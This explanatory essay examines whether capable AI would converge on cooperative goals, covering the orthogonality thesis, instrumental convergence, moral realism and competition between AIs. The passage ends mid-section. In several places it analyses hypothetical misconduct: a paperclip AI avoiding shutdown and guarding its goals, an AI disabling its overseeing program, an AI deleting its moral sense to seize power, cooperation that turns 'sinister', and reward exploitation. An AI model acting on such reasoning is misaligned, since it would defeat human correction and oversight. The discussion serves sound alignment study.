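# Would a Powerful Optimiser Come to Want Cooperation? AI Goals and the Analogy with Evolution

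## What it means for goals to converge

Goal convergence is the claim that agents which start with different goals end up with similar ones. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), it usually takes the hopeful form that a sufficiently capable AI would come to pursue cooperation on the scale of a society or even a cosmos, whatever its builders first made it to do. Whether this is true matters because nobody can yet reliably give an AI exactly the aims its builders intend. An AI that starts with the wrong aims will drift towards better ones if goals converge on something good, but otherwise its builders' mistake will remain.

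The standard example is a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. A superintelligence is an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined one that turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

Two people who agree that someone could build this machine may still disagree about what it would want. One expects it to think about its task, find it pointless, and come to value a community of minds. The other expects it to go on making paperclips. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the first view in order to reject it. Another entry, Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way*, argues for the second. For a friendly plan that yields some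 paperclips, there is generally an unfriendly plan that yields more, and the AI keeps looking until it finds it. Humans could trade with the AI and make paperclips for it, but it would get more by taking them apart and using their atoms to build better machinery.

*Paperclips can't fight back*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes a position in between. It assumes the AI keeps its goal but still predicts a universe full of individual minds, because minds, unlike paperclips, can respond to a new threat. Whether such a universe would prove the hopeful person right depends on what "valuing a community" means.

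### Basic terms

An optimiser is a system or process that steers outcomes towards those that score high on some criterion. A chess program is an optimiser whose criterion is winning. Natural selection is also an optimiser, although it makes no plans and nobody chose its criterion. An agent is an optimiser that chooses actions based on their expected consequences. Saying that an agent "wants" an outcome means that its choices push towards that outcome, and implies nothing about feelings.

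An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final goal. The difference can go unnoticed for a long time. Someone who keeps bees only to sell the honey may look after them as carefully as someone who loves bees, but may stop if the price of honey collapses.

A society-like goal is a final goal that many distinct agents live and act together under shared rules, with each agent counting for something in its own right. If the paperclip AI posts a million thinking guards around its stock, the guards may well form a society. But the AI does not have a society-like goal if it values each guard only for the paperclips that guard saves.

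Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. A singleton can therefore contain a society of varied, independent agents pursuing their own ends. Bostrom adds that if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same values, they would together count as the single agency, so goal convergence could itself create a singleton.

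Similar goals do not guarantee peace, however. Two agents that each want to own the whole galaxy have converged in one sense, but only one can succeed, so they have a strong reason to fight.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. The name and the standard statement come from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). The name refers to the perpendicular axes of a graph, with intelligence on one and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allows exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complex goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

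Arbital distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. The weak form is only the claim that such a mind is possible. The argument is that a mind can work out how to make paperclips, so among all possible designs there is an agent that makes them because it wants them.

According to the strong form, an agent can pursue a goal with no extra difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it, and it needs no blind spot or distortion in its thinking. Arbital explains this with aliens who offer a person a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. To earn the money, the person has to find a policy (a plan for what to do in every situation) that leads to many paperclips. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to find the same thing. Under the strong form, it can be at least as good at the search as the person, or a superintelligent version of the person, would be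 when working for pay.

The orthogonality thesis does not claim that an agent could achieve an impossible goal, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, or that every design can hold every goal. Its strong form claims that wanting paperclips involves no difficulty beyond that of making them. On Arbital's account, this would be false if an agent found it especially hard to keep a paperclip goal over time, or to design a successor that shared it, when a goal such as kindness to all sapient life raised no such trouble. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) challenges the basis of the thesis, arguing that evolved intelligence comes with values built in.

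Neither form is a claim about what sort of AI people will actually produce. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises writers for moving from the claim that a hostile AI is possible to the much stronger claim that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* draws the same distinction between "logical orthogonality", the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser exists somewhere among the possible minds, and "empirical orthogonality", the claim that arbitrary goals remain a plausible end point of realistic training, self-modification and competition. It accepts the logical claim and disputes the empirical one. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* also addresses likelihood, predicting that developers will try only a tiny fraction of the possible designs, close to the models that exist now.

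Instrumental convergence is a claim about means. Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. Even if the paperclip AI doesn't value its own existence, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then make no more paperclips. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes a "default tendency" to seek power that holds for most possible final goals, at least if the agents reason well about means.

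Convergence of instrumental goals is easy to confuse with convergence of final goals. An AI whose final goal is to make paperclips and one whose final goal is to calculate decimals of pi may both try to acquire the same matter and energy. Sharing that instrumental goal doesn't make their final goals any more alike.

### How selection and training work

Natural selection requires that organisms differ from one another, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. The resemblance comes largely from genes, stretches of DNA that influence how a body and its behaviour develop. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes the cycle for an animal species. A generation is born, its members learn throughout their lives, and what they learned is lost when they die. Because some reproduced more than others, the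 balance of traits in the population shifts slightly. Small advantages add up over many cycles. If a gene variant starts as 1 per cent of the copies in a population and leaves 5 per cent more copies per generation than its rival, it makes up half of them after about 94 generations.

An animal's relatives carry many of the same genes, so counting only its own offspring misses part of what selection favours. Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including its effect on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. The weight is 1/2 for a full sibling and 1/8 for a first cousin. A gene for helping tends to spread when rb > c, where r is the relatedness, b the number of extra offspring the relative gains and c the number the helper gives up. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its full sister can raise three more increases its inclusive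 fitness, since 1/2 × 3 is more than 1, but doing the same for a first cousin reduces it, since 1/8 × 3 is only 3/8.

In biology, convergent evolution occurs when separate lineages evolve similar traits that their common ancestor lacked, such as the wings of birds and bats. An outcome is contingent if it depends on accidents of history, so that a rerun could end differently.

AI developers adjust their systems more directly. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters. In gradient descent, the training program runs the network on an example and computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. It calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, the new parameters are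 θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the old parameters, η is the step size and ∇L(θ), the gradient, is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. For a language model, the examples are at first mostly stretches of human writing, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the word, or piece of a word, that came next.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from scores instead of copying correct answers. A human rater, an automatic test or another model scores each attempt, and this score is the reward. The training program then makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more probable and those behind low-scoring ones less so. In a simple version, the change to the parameters is proportional to (R − b)∇log π(a), where R is the reward, b is the average reward and π(a) is the probability the system gave the action it took. Actions that earn more than the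 average reward therefore become more probable.

Fitness, loss and reward are selection targets, the quantities that a selection or training process optimises, as distinct from what the resulting agent wants. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls such a process, whether evolution or a training program, a "base optimizer". It may produce a "mesa-optimizer", a system that itself optimises, and the objective this system uses can differ from the one that shaped it. The paper's example is human and animal brains, which evolution selected for fitness but whose behaviour does not always serve it.

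The paperclip story has two readings, which differ on whether the AI pursues the goal its makers gave it. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with first mentioning the example. According to the entry, he has said he meant an AI whose makers aimed at some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on a target that looks arbitrary to humans. Many people instead take the story to be about an AI whose makers gave it a bad instruction and got what they asked for.

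### Four claims that often travel together

Suppose several very capable AIs with different final goals share the solar system with humanity. The claim that they would cooperate with each other is about their behaviour. They might trade or sign treaties simply because war would waste matter that each could use. Game theory is relevant to this claim, as are experiments in which AI systems bargain or play repeated games, and the record of cooperation among animals and among states.

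Goal convergence in the strict sense is the further claim that the AIs would value cooperation for its own sake. Bostrom describes an AI that wants decimals of pi and promotes human welfare because, in its situation, that is the best way to get them. Once it expects that destroying humanity would yield more decimals, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". Good behaviour while cooperation is useful to an AI is therefore weak evidence about its final goals. Better evidence would come from cases where an AI would gain from betrayal and nobody would notice, or from studies of the internal workings of trained systems. Evolved animals are also relevant if some of them now want for its own sake something that once merely helped their ancestors reproduce. The usefulness of cooperation could also give an agent a reason to change its final goals. Bostrom notes that an agent might make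 keeping its commitments a final goal, and let others verify this, because they would not deal with it otherwise.

Two AIs could cooperate reliably with each other and still disregard people's interests. Whether they would also cooperate with humans depends on what humans can offer or threaten, and on whether the AIs' goals give humans any weight. Relevant evidence includes how powerful societies have treated weaker ones, and tests of how AI systems treat people who can do nothing for them. Even the optimistic *Paperclips can't fight back* treats special deference to human-like intelligence as something that designers would need to add.

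The remaining claim is that the result would be good by human standards. Commenters on *Paperclips can't fight back* questioned this. One pointed out that a council of diverse intelligences on every planet might live in constant torment if that made paperclips faster, or might not be moral patients (beings whose welfare matters for its own sake). Another would prefer an empty universe to one full of anxious paperclip guards. Observing how AIs behave cannot settle whether the result would be good, because that also requires some account of what such minds experience, if anything, and a judgement about which lives and societies are worth having. The outcome could also be good without any cooperation among AIs, since a lone machine might look after people very well.

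### Five proposed routes

Writers have suggested five ways in which AIs might arrive at cooperative goals, or something close to them. The first is reasoning. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) defend the view that a general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them. This would lead AIs to shared goals if one adds moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Second, competition between AIs could select for some goals over others. It might reward the pursuit of intelligence itself, as *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* proposes, or build up the diversity that Beren Millidge finds in nature in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025). Third, AIs might cooperate because they all benefit. A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to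 serve goals* calls cooperation a convergent value for agents whose whole world is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains from betraying the other in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Fourth, physical distance might force an expanding AI to create many separate minds, because no signal travels faster than light and, as *Paperclips can't fight back* argues, local threats need a quick local response. Finally, training on human text might give an AI human values along with human knowledge. The "practical" version of the orthogonality thesis, which *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* attributes to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, raises this possibility.

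## Whether intelligence by itself settles what an agent wants

The hope that an AI could reason its way to cooperative goals depends on better thinking changing what an agent wants. If better thinking improved an agent's final goals, the builders of a paperclip AI could get it to stop valuing paperclips by making it more intelligent. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis deny that thinking must have this effect. They distinguish an agent's intelligence from the desires it serves, and describe ways to build an intelligent agent with almost any goal.

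### Skill without the desire

To choose a plan, an agent has to predict the result of each available plan, rank the results and take the plan whose result ranks highest. Suppose one plan for a steelworks would yield a million paperclips and no bridges, and another would yield ten bridges and no paperclips. An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants bridges can agree on these figures and still choose different plans, because they rank the results differently. The core of Bostrom's case is that a search for effective plans can serve any goal, so improving the search need not change the goal.

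Learning might still create new desires. An AI that studied the world long enough might come to believe that turning the universe into paperclips is a waste, and that belief might be enough to stop it from doing so. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that a belief alone never moves anyone to act. Learning that a shop sells umbrellas leads a person to go there only if they want to stay dry. If Hume was right, no discovery could overturn an AI's goals without help from some desire it already had.

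Bostrom's thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an AI might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. It might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring those particular beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires, yet still steers the world towards some target. Any of these possibilities would be enough for the thesis to hold, because it claims only that such an agent could exist.

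Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pleasures and pains as most people do, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at predicting and planning, which is all that "intelligence" means in the thesis.

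A sceptic about the thesis can draw the opposite lesson, arguing that a far cleverer man would see that the day of the week has no bearing on how bad a pain is, and that an AI far cleverer than any human would see that paperclips are not worth having. This argument needs the assumption that greater intelligence would enable the man to recognise which ends deserve pursuit, because correcting errors would not be enough to change his preferences. He already knows that weekdays are only a convention, he has made no factual mistake that more thought could correct, and his preferences don't contradict one another.

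Yudkowsky makes the related point that a mind can understand a value without holding it. In Arbital's example, people whom aliens pay to make paperclips would not come to love paperclips by making them. Similarly, a paperclip AI might learn to predict which acts people find kind better than any human can, because that would help it gain their trust and obtain their steel, without coming to value kindness. If its makers told it, once it was clever enough, to do what they had really meant, it would understand the instruction but obey only if its existing goals already gave some weight to what they meant.

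### Building an agent around any goal

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* describes how such agents could come about. It defends a restricted version of the thesis, in which highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not too complex to manage and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could not function.

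He starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. In outline, AIXI considers every hypothesis about its surroundings that a computer program could express, and gives more weight to the simpler ones that fit what it has observed. It then picks the action a with the highest expected reward, Σ w(h) E(R | a, h), where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h, w(h) is the weight of h, and E(R | a, h) is the total reward R to expect from a if h is true. The reward can track anything measurable. If it tracked poems instead of paperclips, the agent would act differently but still choose its actions by the same method.

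Armstrong then imagines that an agent of this kind, with some goal G, designs an AI that could run in the real world and would serve G as well as possible. The product would be a clever agent with goal G. The designer could never exist, but the argument needs only the design to be possible. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that for some G the designer would fail, and Armstrong sets out what else that person must accept. The list includes these claims:

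- No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
- A human society would fail to design one even if it badly wanted to and had a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
- A rich and highly motivated society that set out to achieve G itself could not do so.
- No pattern of rewards could train a highly efficient intelligence to pursue G, and no evolutionary pressure could produce one.

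The claim about a motivated society is the easiest to test against experience. People have built pyramids and landed on the Moon, and it is hard to name a physically achievable project that a whole society could not pursue competently if it chose to. But most of the workers took part for pay, for glory or out of fear, so the example shows people pursuing with great skill a goal that was only a means to something else.

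Armstrong turns such a goal into a final one by building the source of the incentive into the machine. The machine combines a human-level AI that cares above all about its own survival with a simple program that measures progress towards G and punishes or erases the AI if progress stops. Together they pursue G, but the AI has a strong reason to disable the program, and is more likely to succeed as it becomes more intelligent.

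For superintelligence, he instead combines a human-level AI that has goal G with an Oracle, which he defines as a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. The human-level AI could ask the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, then take the one that best served G. Together they would have superhuman foresight and still pursue G. Anyone who thinks that superintelligence forces an agent towards particular goals must therefore hold that nobody could build an Oracle, or that its predictions would fail whenever an agent with other goals asked for them.

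Some goals may be impossible for any superintelligence built by humans. The thesis would then be false, but that would be little comfort, because many dreadful goals might still be possible. Goal convergence is a much stronger claim. As Armstrong defines it, every superintelligence designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals, even if its designers foresaw this and tried to prevent it. A builder who wanted an AI to have goal G would use every available trick to stop it from drifting away from G, and so would an AI with goal G that was improving itself. Armstrong adds that a builder's failure would not be evidence of convergence, because AIs whose builders aimed at G and missed might end up with a wider range of goals instead of converging on one.

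### The route through moral discovery

A superintelligence might still learn something that changed its mind. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, credits Olle Häggström with an argument that it would, which has three premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A superintelligence would find out which ones they are.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is moved to do it.

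It follows that a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it ought to do. The premise about truth is moral realism, the premise about discovery denies moral scepticism, and the premise about motivation is motivational internalism.

In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of the specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, while about 45 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. If views on realism and internalism were independent, about 27 per cent of the specialists would hold both. Dung thinks it is clear that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

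Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares discovering moral truths to discovering mathematical ones. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who prove the same theorem all reach the same result, and if morality is like mathematics, they may all reach the same morality. She claims only a decent chance of this, because what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them are still open questions.

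The comparison between ethics and mathematics has some force. Nobody detects mathematical truths with an instrument, yet an AI could hardly take over the world without knowing many of them, and it would be strange if a mind that reasoned well about everything else could not reason about ethics. Learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may even depend on each other. Dung discusses this hypothesis, which the philosopher Peter Railton bases on evidence such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths.

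Still, mathematical mistakes hinder an AI in pursuing its goals in a way that moral mistakes do not. An AI that makes paperclips will make fewer if it gets its sums wrong, but believing that murder is fine won't reduce its output as long as it correctly predicts how people will react to murder. Training and experience would push it towards true beliefs about what people condemn, though they might leave it with any belief at all about what is wrong.

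Dung is willing to grant that a superintelligence might discover what is morally right. It might write the best ethics papers in the world and correctly answer any question about what it ought to do. Whether it would act on those answers then depends on whether knowing them would motivate it.

The standard counterexample to internalism is the amoralist, a person who knows a lot about ethics but has no motivation to do what she says she ought to do. Some psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists usually accept that such people exist but deny that they make genuine moral judgements. On one account, the amoralist uses "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory, and on another, she has not fully grasped the concept.

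Dung replies to Häggström's argument by applying the same reasoning to an AI. Internalism allows that a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. It implies only that such an AI never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says is "not comforting."

Saying that a real superintelligence must make genuine moral judgements, because otherwise it would have failed to understand something, builds the good motive into the definition of superintelligence. A machine with the same powers of prediction, invention and persuasion but no genuine moral judgements would not count as a superintelligence under that definition, but it would be just as dangerous.

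Many internalists hold only that a moral judgement motivates a person who is psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can override it. An AI might not be psychologically normal in any human sense. Even if it had a weak desire to be merciful, a stronger desire to make paperclips could override it, as a smoker's craving can override the wish to quit. Sekatskaya also distinguishes recognising an obligation from being compelled to fulfil it, since agents can break moral laws but not physical ones.

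Even if all three premises are true and the motive outweighs the others, the result could be bad for people. If only pleasure has moral value, morality might require replacing humans with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure, which need not be a society. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments, for example in an evolutionary framework, that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not wish to advocate it. Dung comments that people probably ought not to resist in such a case. On Sekatskaya's account, an AI that had found the true morality would be obliged to disobey human demands that contradicted it. Moral discovery would lead to a society-like goal only if a society of many agents happened to have moral value, and it would protect humans only if they happened to have moral value.

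### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon raise a different objection, that the usual argument for danger from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control refers to general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal refers to instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense, but deny that the two can be combined to show that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence, because they are about different kinds of intelligence.

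They argue that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. A person raised to care only about counting grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. So it would be odd if an intellect far beyond the human one could not also reflect on its goals and change them.

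Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, to show where they think the usual argument goes wrong. According to that argument, the machine could think that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that a bribe would make its opponent lose, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it supposedly could not think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing a person because stabbing hurts. Müller and Cannon see no principled place to draw this line. They argue that a machine clever enough to look beyond the board for ways to win has already learned to consider what is relevant, and they ask why it would not also consider the relevance of its own goals.

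A defender of orthogonality can accept that the Go machine could have every thought on Müller and Cannon's list, but deny that it would have a reason to act on all of them. The machine might well use the fact that stabbing hurts people. It could even conclude that some things matter more morally than Go, but its own goal would give it no reason to act on that conclusion. Dung answers Müller and Cannon along these lines, arguing that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goal but might have no motive to change it, because doing so would usually mean getting less of what it currently wants.

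Another of their illustrations supports the same conclusion. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may give up a battle to win the war. The general thinks more broadly, but she redefines each smaller problem in order to win the war, and in the example she never questions whether to want victory. An AI would need to think that broadly to be dangerous, and it could do so while its final goal stayed fixed.

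People do revise goals they hold for their own sake, and Dung offers two replies to this objection. The first compares an AI's final goals to basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. This comparison helps little, because people also care about many other things for their own sake and revise many of those goals. The second reply is that many AI systems get their goals from a process separate from their reasoning, so human experience may be a poor guide to them.

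Bostrom suggests that people let their values drift because they often do not know precisely what those values are. The argument that an agent would protect its goal is therefore strongest for an agent with one sharply defined goal, like the machine in the paperclip story. It is weaker for a system whose training has left it with confused, half-formed preferences. Such a system might have to interpret its own goals before it could protect them, and reflection could then change what it wants, though not necessarily in ways humans would like.

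### Whether an intelligence could do without values

Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues that no capable mind could resemble the machine in the paperclip story. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026, an intelligence without values of its own would be overwhelmed by possibilities, so knowledge and values have to develop together.

No agent can examine every sequence of events that might matter to it, a difficulty known as the frame problem. Chess offers about 30 moves at each turn, and Heylighen takes a game to last about 60 turns. That gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, forms. The physical world doesn't even have a fixed list of moves. Faster computers would not help, because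 no physical computer could examine this many possibilities.

Animals cope because evolution has given them quick judgements about what matters. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. The animal also notices dangers and opportunities and mostly ignores the background. Heylighen describes values as filters for relevance. An agent can also search by taking whichever next step looks most promising, but it must already have some way to judge whether a step is going in the right direction.

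On this account, large language models have such a filter too. They produce plausible continuations of text, and they learned what is plausible from human authors, whose writing reflects human values as well as human knowledge. If someone asks a language model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will look into machinery and materials. Heylighen puts the probability of it proposing human flesh as a raw material at zero, unless perhaps it does so because it has read about Bostrom's example.

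He argues that an AI that judged everything by its effect on paperclips would bring back the frame problem. To remove every obstacle to production, it would have to consider rust, hurricanes, termites, software bugs and every living person, and then how its remedies might interfere with each other, as when replacing wood with metal to stop termites introduces rust. Forcing a system to maximise one measure would also make it less creative and encourage it to exploit loopholes in the measure.

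Heylighen argues persuasively that no agent could consider everything, so any capable agent needs a sense of what is worth considering. But that sense need not include human values, or even decent ones. He gives chess as an example of a search too large to complete, yet chess programs beat the best human players. A program such as AlphaZero estimates how likely each position is to lead to a win and looks closely at only the more promising moves. Those estimates are values in Heylighen's sense, but they all serve the narrow goal of winning the game.

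Training can also select for a goal that nobody intended. Dung notes that reinforcement learning can make a system excellent at earning almost any reward, provided that the reward does not come too rarely. Some systems trained on video games have collected points by going round in circles instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce skill across a wide range of real-world tasks. If it could not, the range of likely goals would be narrower, but people might still find the remaining goals bizarre.

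An AI would not have to remove every possible obstacle, even if the list is endless. A company cannot foresee everything that might go wrong with a factory, so it deals with the most likely problems and reacts to the rest. A paperclip AI could do the same.

Orthogonality is harder to defend for an AI that learned its sense of relevance from human writing. Such an AI might be unable to separate the useful part of its common sense from the moral part, though whether this happens is a question about trained systems. But this is only one way of building an AI, and Heylighen himself allows for others. He warns that AI agents selected for their ability to copy themselves could evolve values that conflict with human ones, and might compete with people for electricity. Such agents would be intelligent and dangerous, and would have a well-developed sense of what matters to them. His argument therefore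 counts against a bare goal attached to an exhaustive search, but not against a strange goal with good heuristics built up around it.

### Whether an agent would keep its moral sense

Sekatskaya describes how an AI could come to share human morality even if moral realism is false. On this view, people have a moral sense because it solved problems for their ancestors, clever primates who lived in small groups, had to cooperate and put great effort into raising children. Some of its rules may suit any intelligent social being. A group whose members felt free to kill each other would probably die out, so a rule against such killing could evolve separately many times, as wings did. An AI might work out such rules for itself, or inherit them from human writing and its training. Sekatskaya calls the result a human-friendly digital moral sense. She expects AIs to adopt it only if they live in a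 society where cooperation still benefits its members.

A rule against killing members of one's own group does not cover outsiders. AIs that lived mainly among other AIs might evolve a strict morality for dealing with each other but no concern for humans.

An AI with a human-friendly moral sense could get rid of it. Unlike people, who cannot rewire their brains at will, an AI that controlled the computers it runs on could rewrite its own parameters. If only its moral sense kept it from seizing power, it could delete that sense and then do so.

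To show why an AI might refuse to delete its concern for people, Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill". Evolution made humans feel compassion for babies, but a person who takes the pill will stop caring about them and may even enjoy killing them. Someone offers a reward for taking it and guarantees there will be no consequences. Sekatskaya expects people with a moral sense to refuse. They know they would feel no regret afterwards, but they judge the pill by the values they have now and find the outcome horrible. An AI could reason in the same way. Sekatskaya thinks it would do so if it were a free agent, able to change itself for its own reasons, and wholeheartedly identified with its moral sense. She also thinks the law would have to recognise it as an agent.

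Bostrom's claim that an agent will usually try to keep its final goals unchanged supports her. If an AI cares about people today, it can predict that a version of itself without that concern would treat them worse, so it has a reason to preserve the concern. But the same reasoning applies to any final goal. The paperclip AI would refuse a compassion pill because a compassionate successor would make fewer paperclips. The thought experiment explains how a good AI might stay good, but it gives no reason to think that a bad one would improve. If anything, it suggests that goals become harder to shift once an agent can protect them.

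Whether the AI refuses the pill also depends on how much it cares about people. Suppose it values both human welfare and paperclips, and adds the two together. If it keeps its concern for people, it expects 10 units of welfare and 100 of paperclips, a total of 110. If it deletes the concern, it expects no welfare but 150 units of paperclips. Deletion scores higher by its current values, so it takes the pill. People refuse Sekatskaya's pill because they care about babies far more than about the reward. Her argument therefore depends heavily on the condition that the AI identify wholeheartedly with its moral sense, and having some moral feeling would not meet that condition.

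Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. It might do so to please or frustrate other agents who have preferences about its goals. It might want to become a different sort of agent, such as one motivated by compassion. It might also drop part of a complicated goal because storing that part takes more resources than the small chance of needing it justifies. An AI that expected to meet humans very rarely could discard a minor concern for them for this reason. Of these motives, only the wish to become compassionate reliably leads to better values, and an agent with that wish already partly has those values.

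### Possible and likely

None of these arguments shows how often powerful AIs would have strange or hostile goals. The orthogonality thesis would be true whether one superintelligence in a hundred wanted only paperclips or ninety-nine did. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans.

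The name of the orthogonality thesis can be confusing because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Two traits can be correlated even when most combinations of them are possible. A very tall person can be very light, for example, but knowing someone's height still helps in guessing their weight. Similarly, almost every pairing of intelligence and goals could be possible even if the clever AIs that people actually build cluster around a few kinds of goal.

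Armstrong's arguments count against the claim that every superintelligence must end up with one of a small set of goals, but they do not rule out that most will want similar things. A person could agree that Oracles are possible, and that a determined builder could produce a superintelligence with goal G, and still expect most superintelligences to have similar goals because few builders would choose G. Armstrong says his arguments make the orthogonality thesis more likely for agents that people could build, but do not prove it. He also expects the first AIs to come from particular teams, using particular methods and aiming at a narrow range of goals. He says that for these AIs the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence alone will not guarantee good goals.

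Pessimists can make the opposite mistake of concluding that a superintelligence would almost certainly be hostile because only a tiny fraction of possible goals would leave humans alive and well. That would follow if someone picked its goal at random, with every possibility equally likely, but nobody builds an AI that way. Almost all developers want an AI that people can live with, and if goals that allow this turn out to be about as easy to instil as any others, most AIs may have them. It might also prove impossible to understand social life well without acquiring something like social feeling.

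Bostrom also makes claims about likelihood, and they point in both directions. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a particular island, than one with human-like values. He also thinks a superintelligence made by copying and then improving a human brain might keep some of the person's motives, although the copying could corrupt them. These predictions are about particular ways of making a mind, and we cannot choose between them by showing what is possible. The odds depend on what developers reward, what their systems learn from, and which AIs survive when several compete.

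## Whether competition would favour some goals over others

Suppose many AI systems with different goals compete for computers, electricity and customers, and systems with some goals spread faster than the rest. Eventually most systems would have those goals, even though no system had changed its own goal or discovered a moral truth.

Competition could favour some AI goals over others even if AIs don't reproduce as animals do. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and unequal spread) can hold outside biology. Web browsers meet all three. Google's Chrome won so many users that Microsoft now bases its own browser, Edge, on the same underlying technology, which has spread Chrome's design further. Similarly, if a company copied the methods behind a competitor's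 successful AI, its own AI might end up with the same goals.

### How a small advantage adds up

The standard description of this process is the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is type i's share of the population, fᵢ is its growth rate, and f̄ is the population's average growth rate. A type's share rises when it grows faster than average and falls when it grows more slowly.

If two types of AI start with equal shares, and one grows by 2 per cent per period and the other by 1 per cent, the average growth rate is at first 1.5 per cent. The faster type's share therefore initially rises by only 0.5 × 0.005, or a quarter of a percentage point, per period. But the ratio of the faster type to the slower doubles about every 70 periods, so after 700 periods the faster type outnumbers the slower by about 1,000 to 1.

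The slower type has not died out. If each type began with 1,000 members, there are now about a million of the slower type and a billion of the faster. The slower type disappears only if the faster one takes something the slower one needs, such as land or power.

An agent's goals affect its growth rate only through its behaviour. If a paperclip AI and an AI that values intelligence for its own sake build computers and power stations equally fast, their shares never change. Anyone who claims that selection favours a particular final goal therefore has to show that agents with that goal behave differently from agents that pursue the same thing as a means.

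### Intelligence as the winning goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, argues that agents that value intelligence for its own sake would outcompete agents with narrow goals, because a narrow goal takes effort to maintain.

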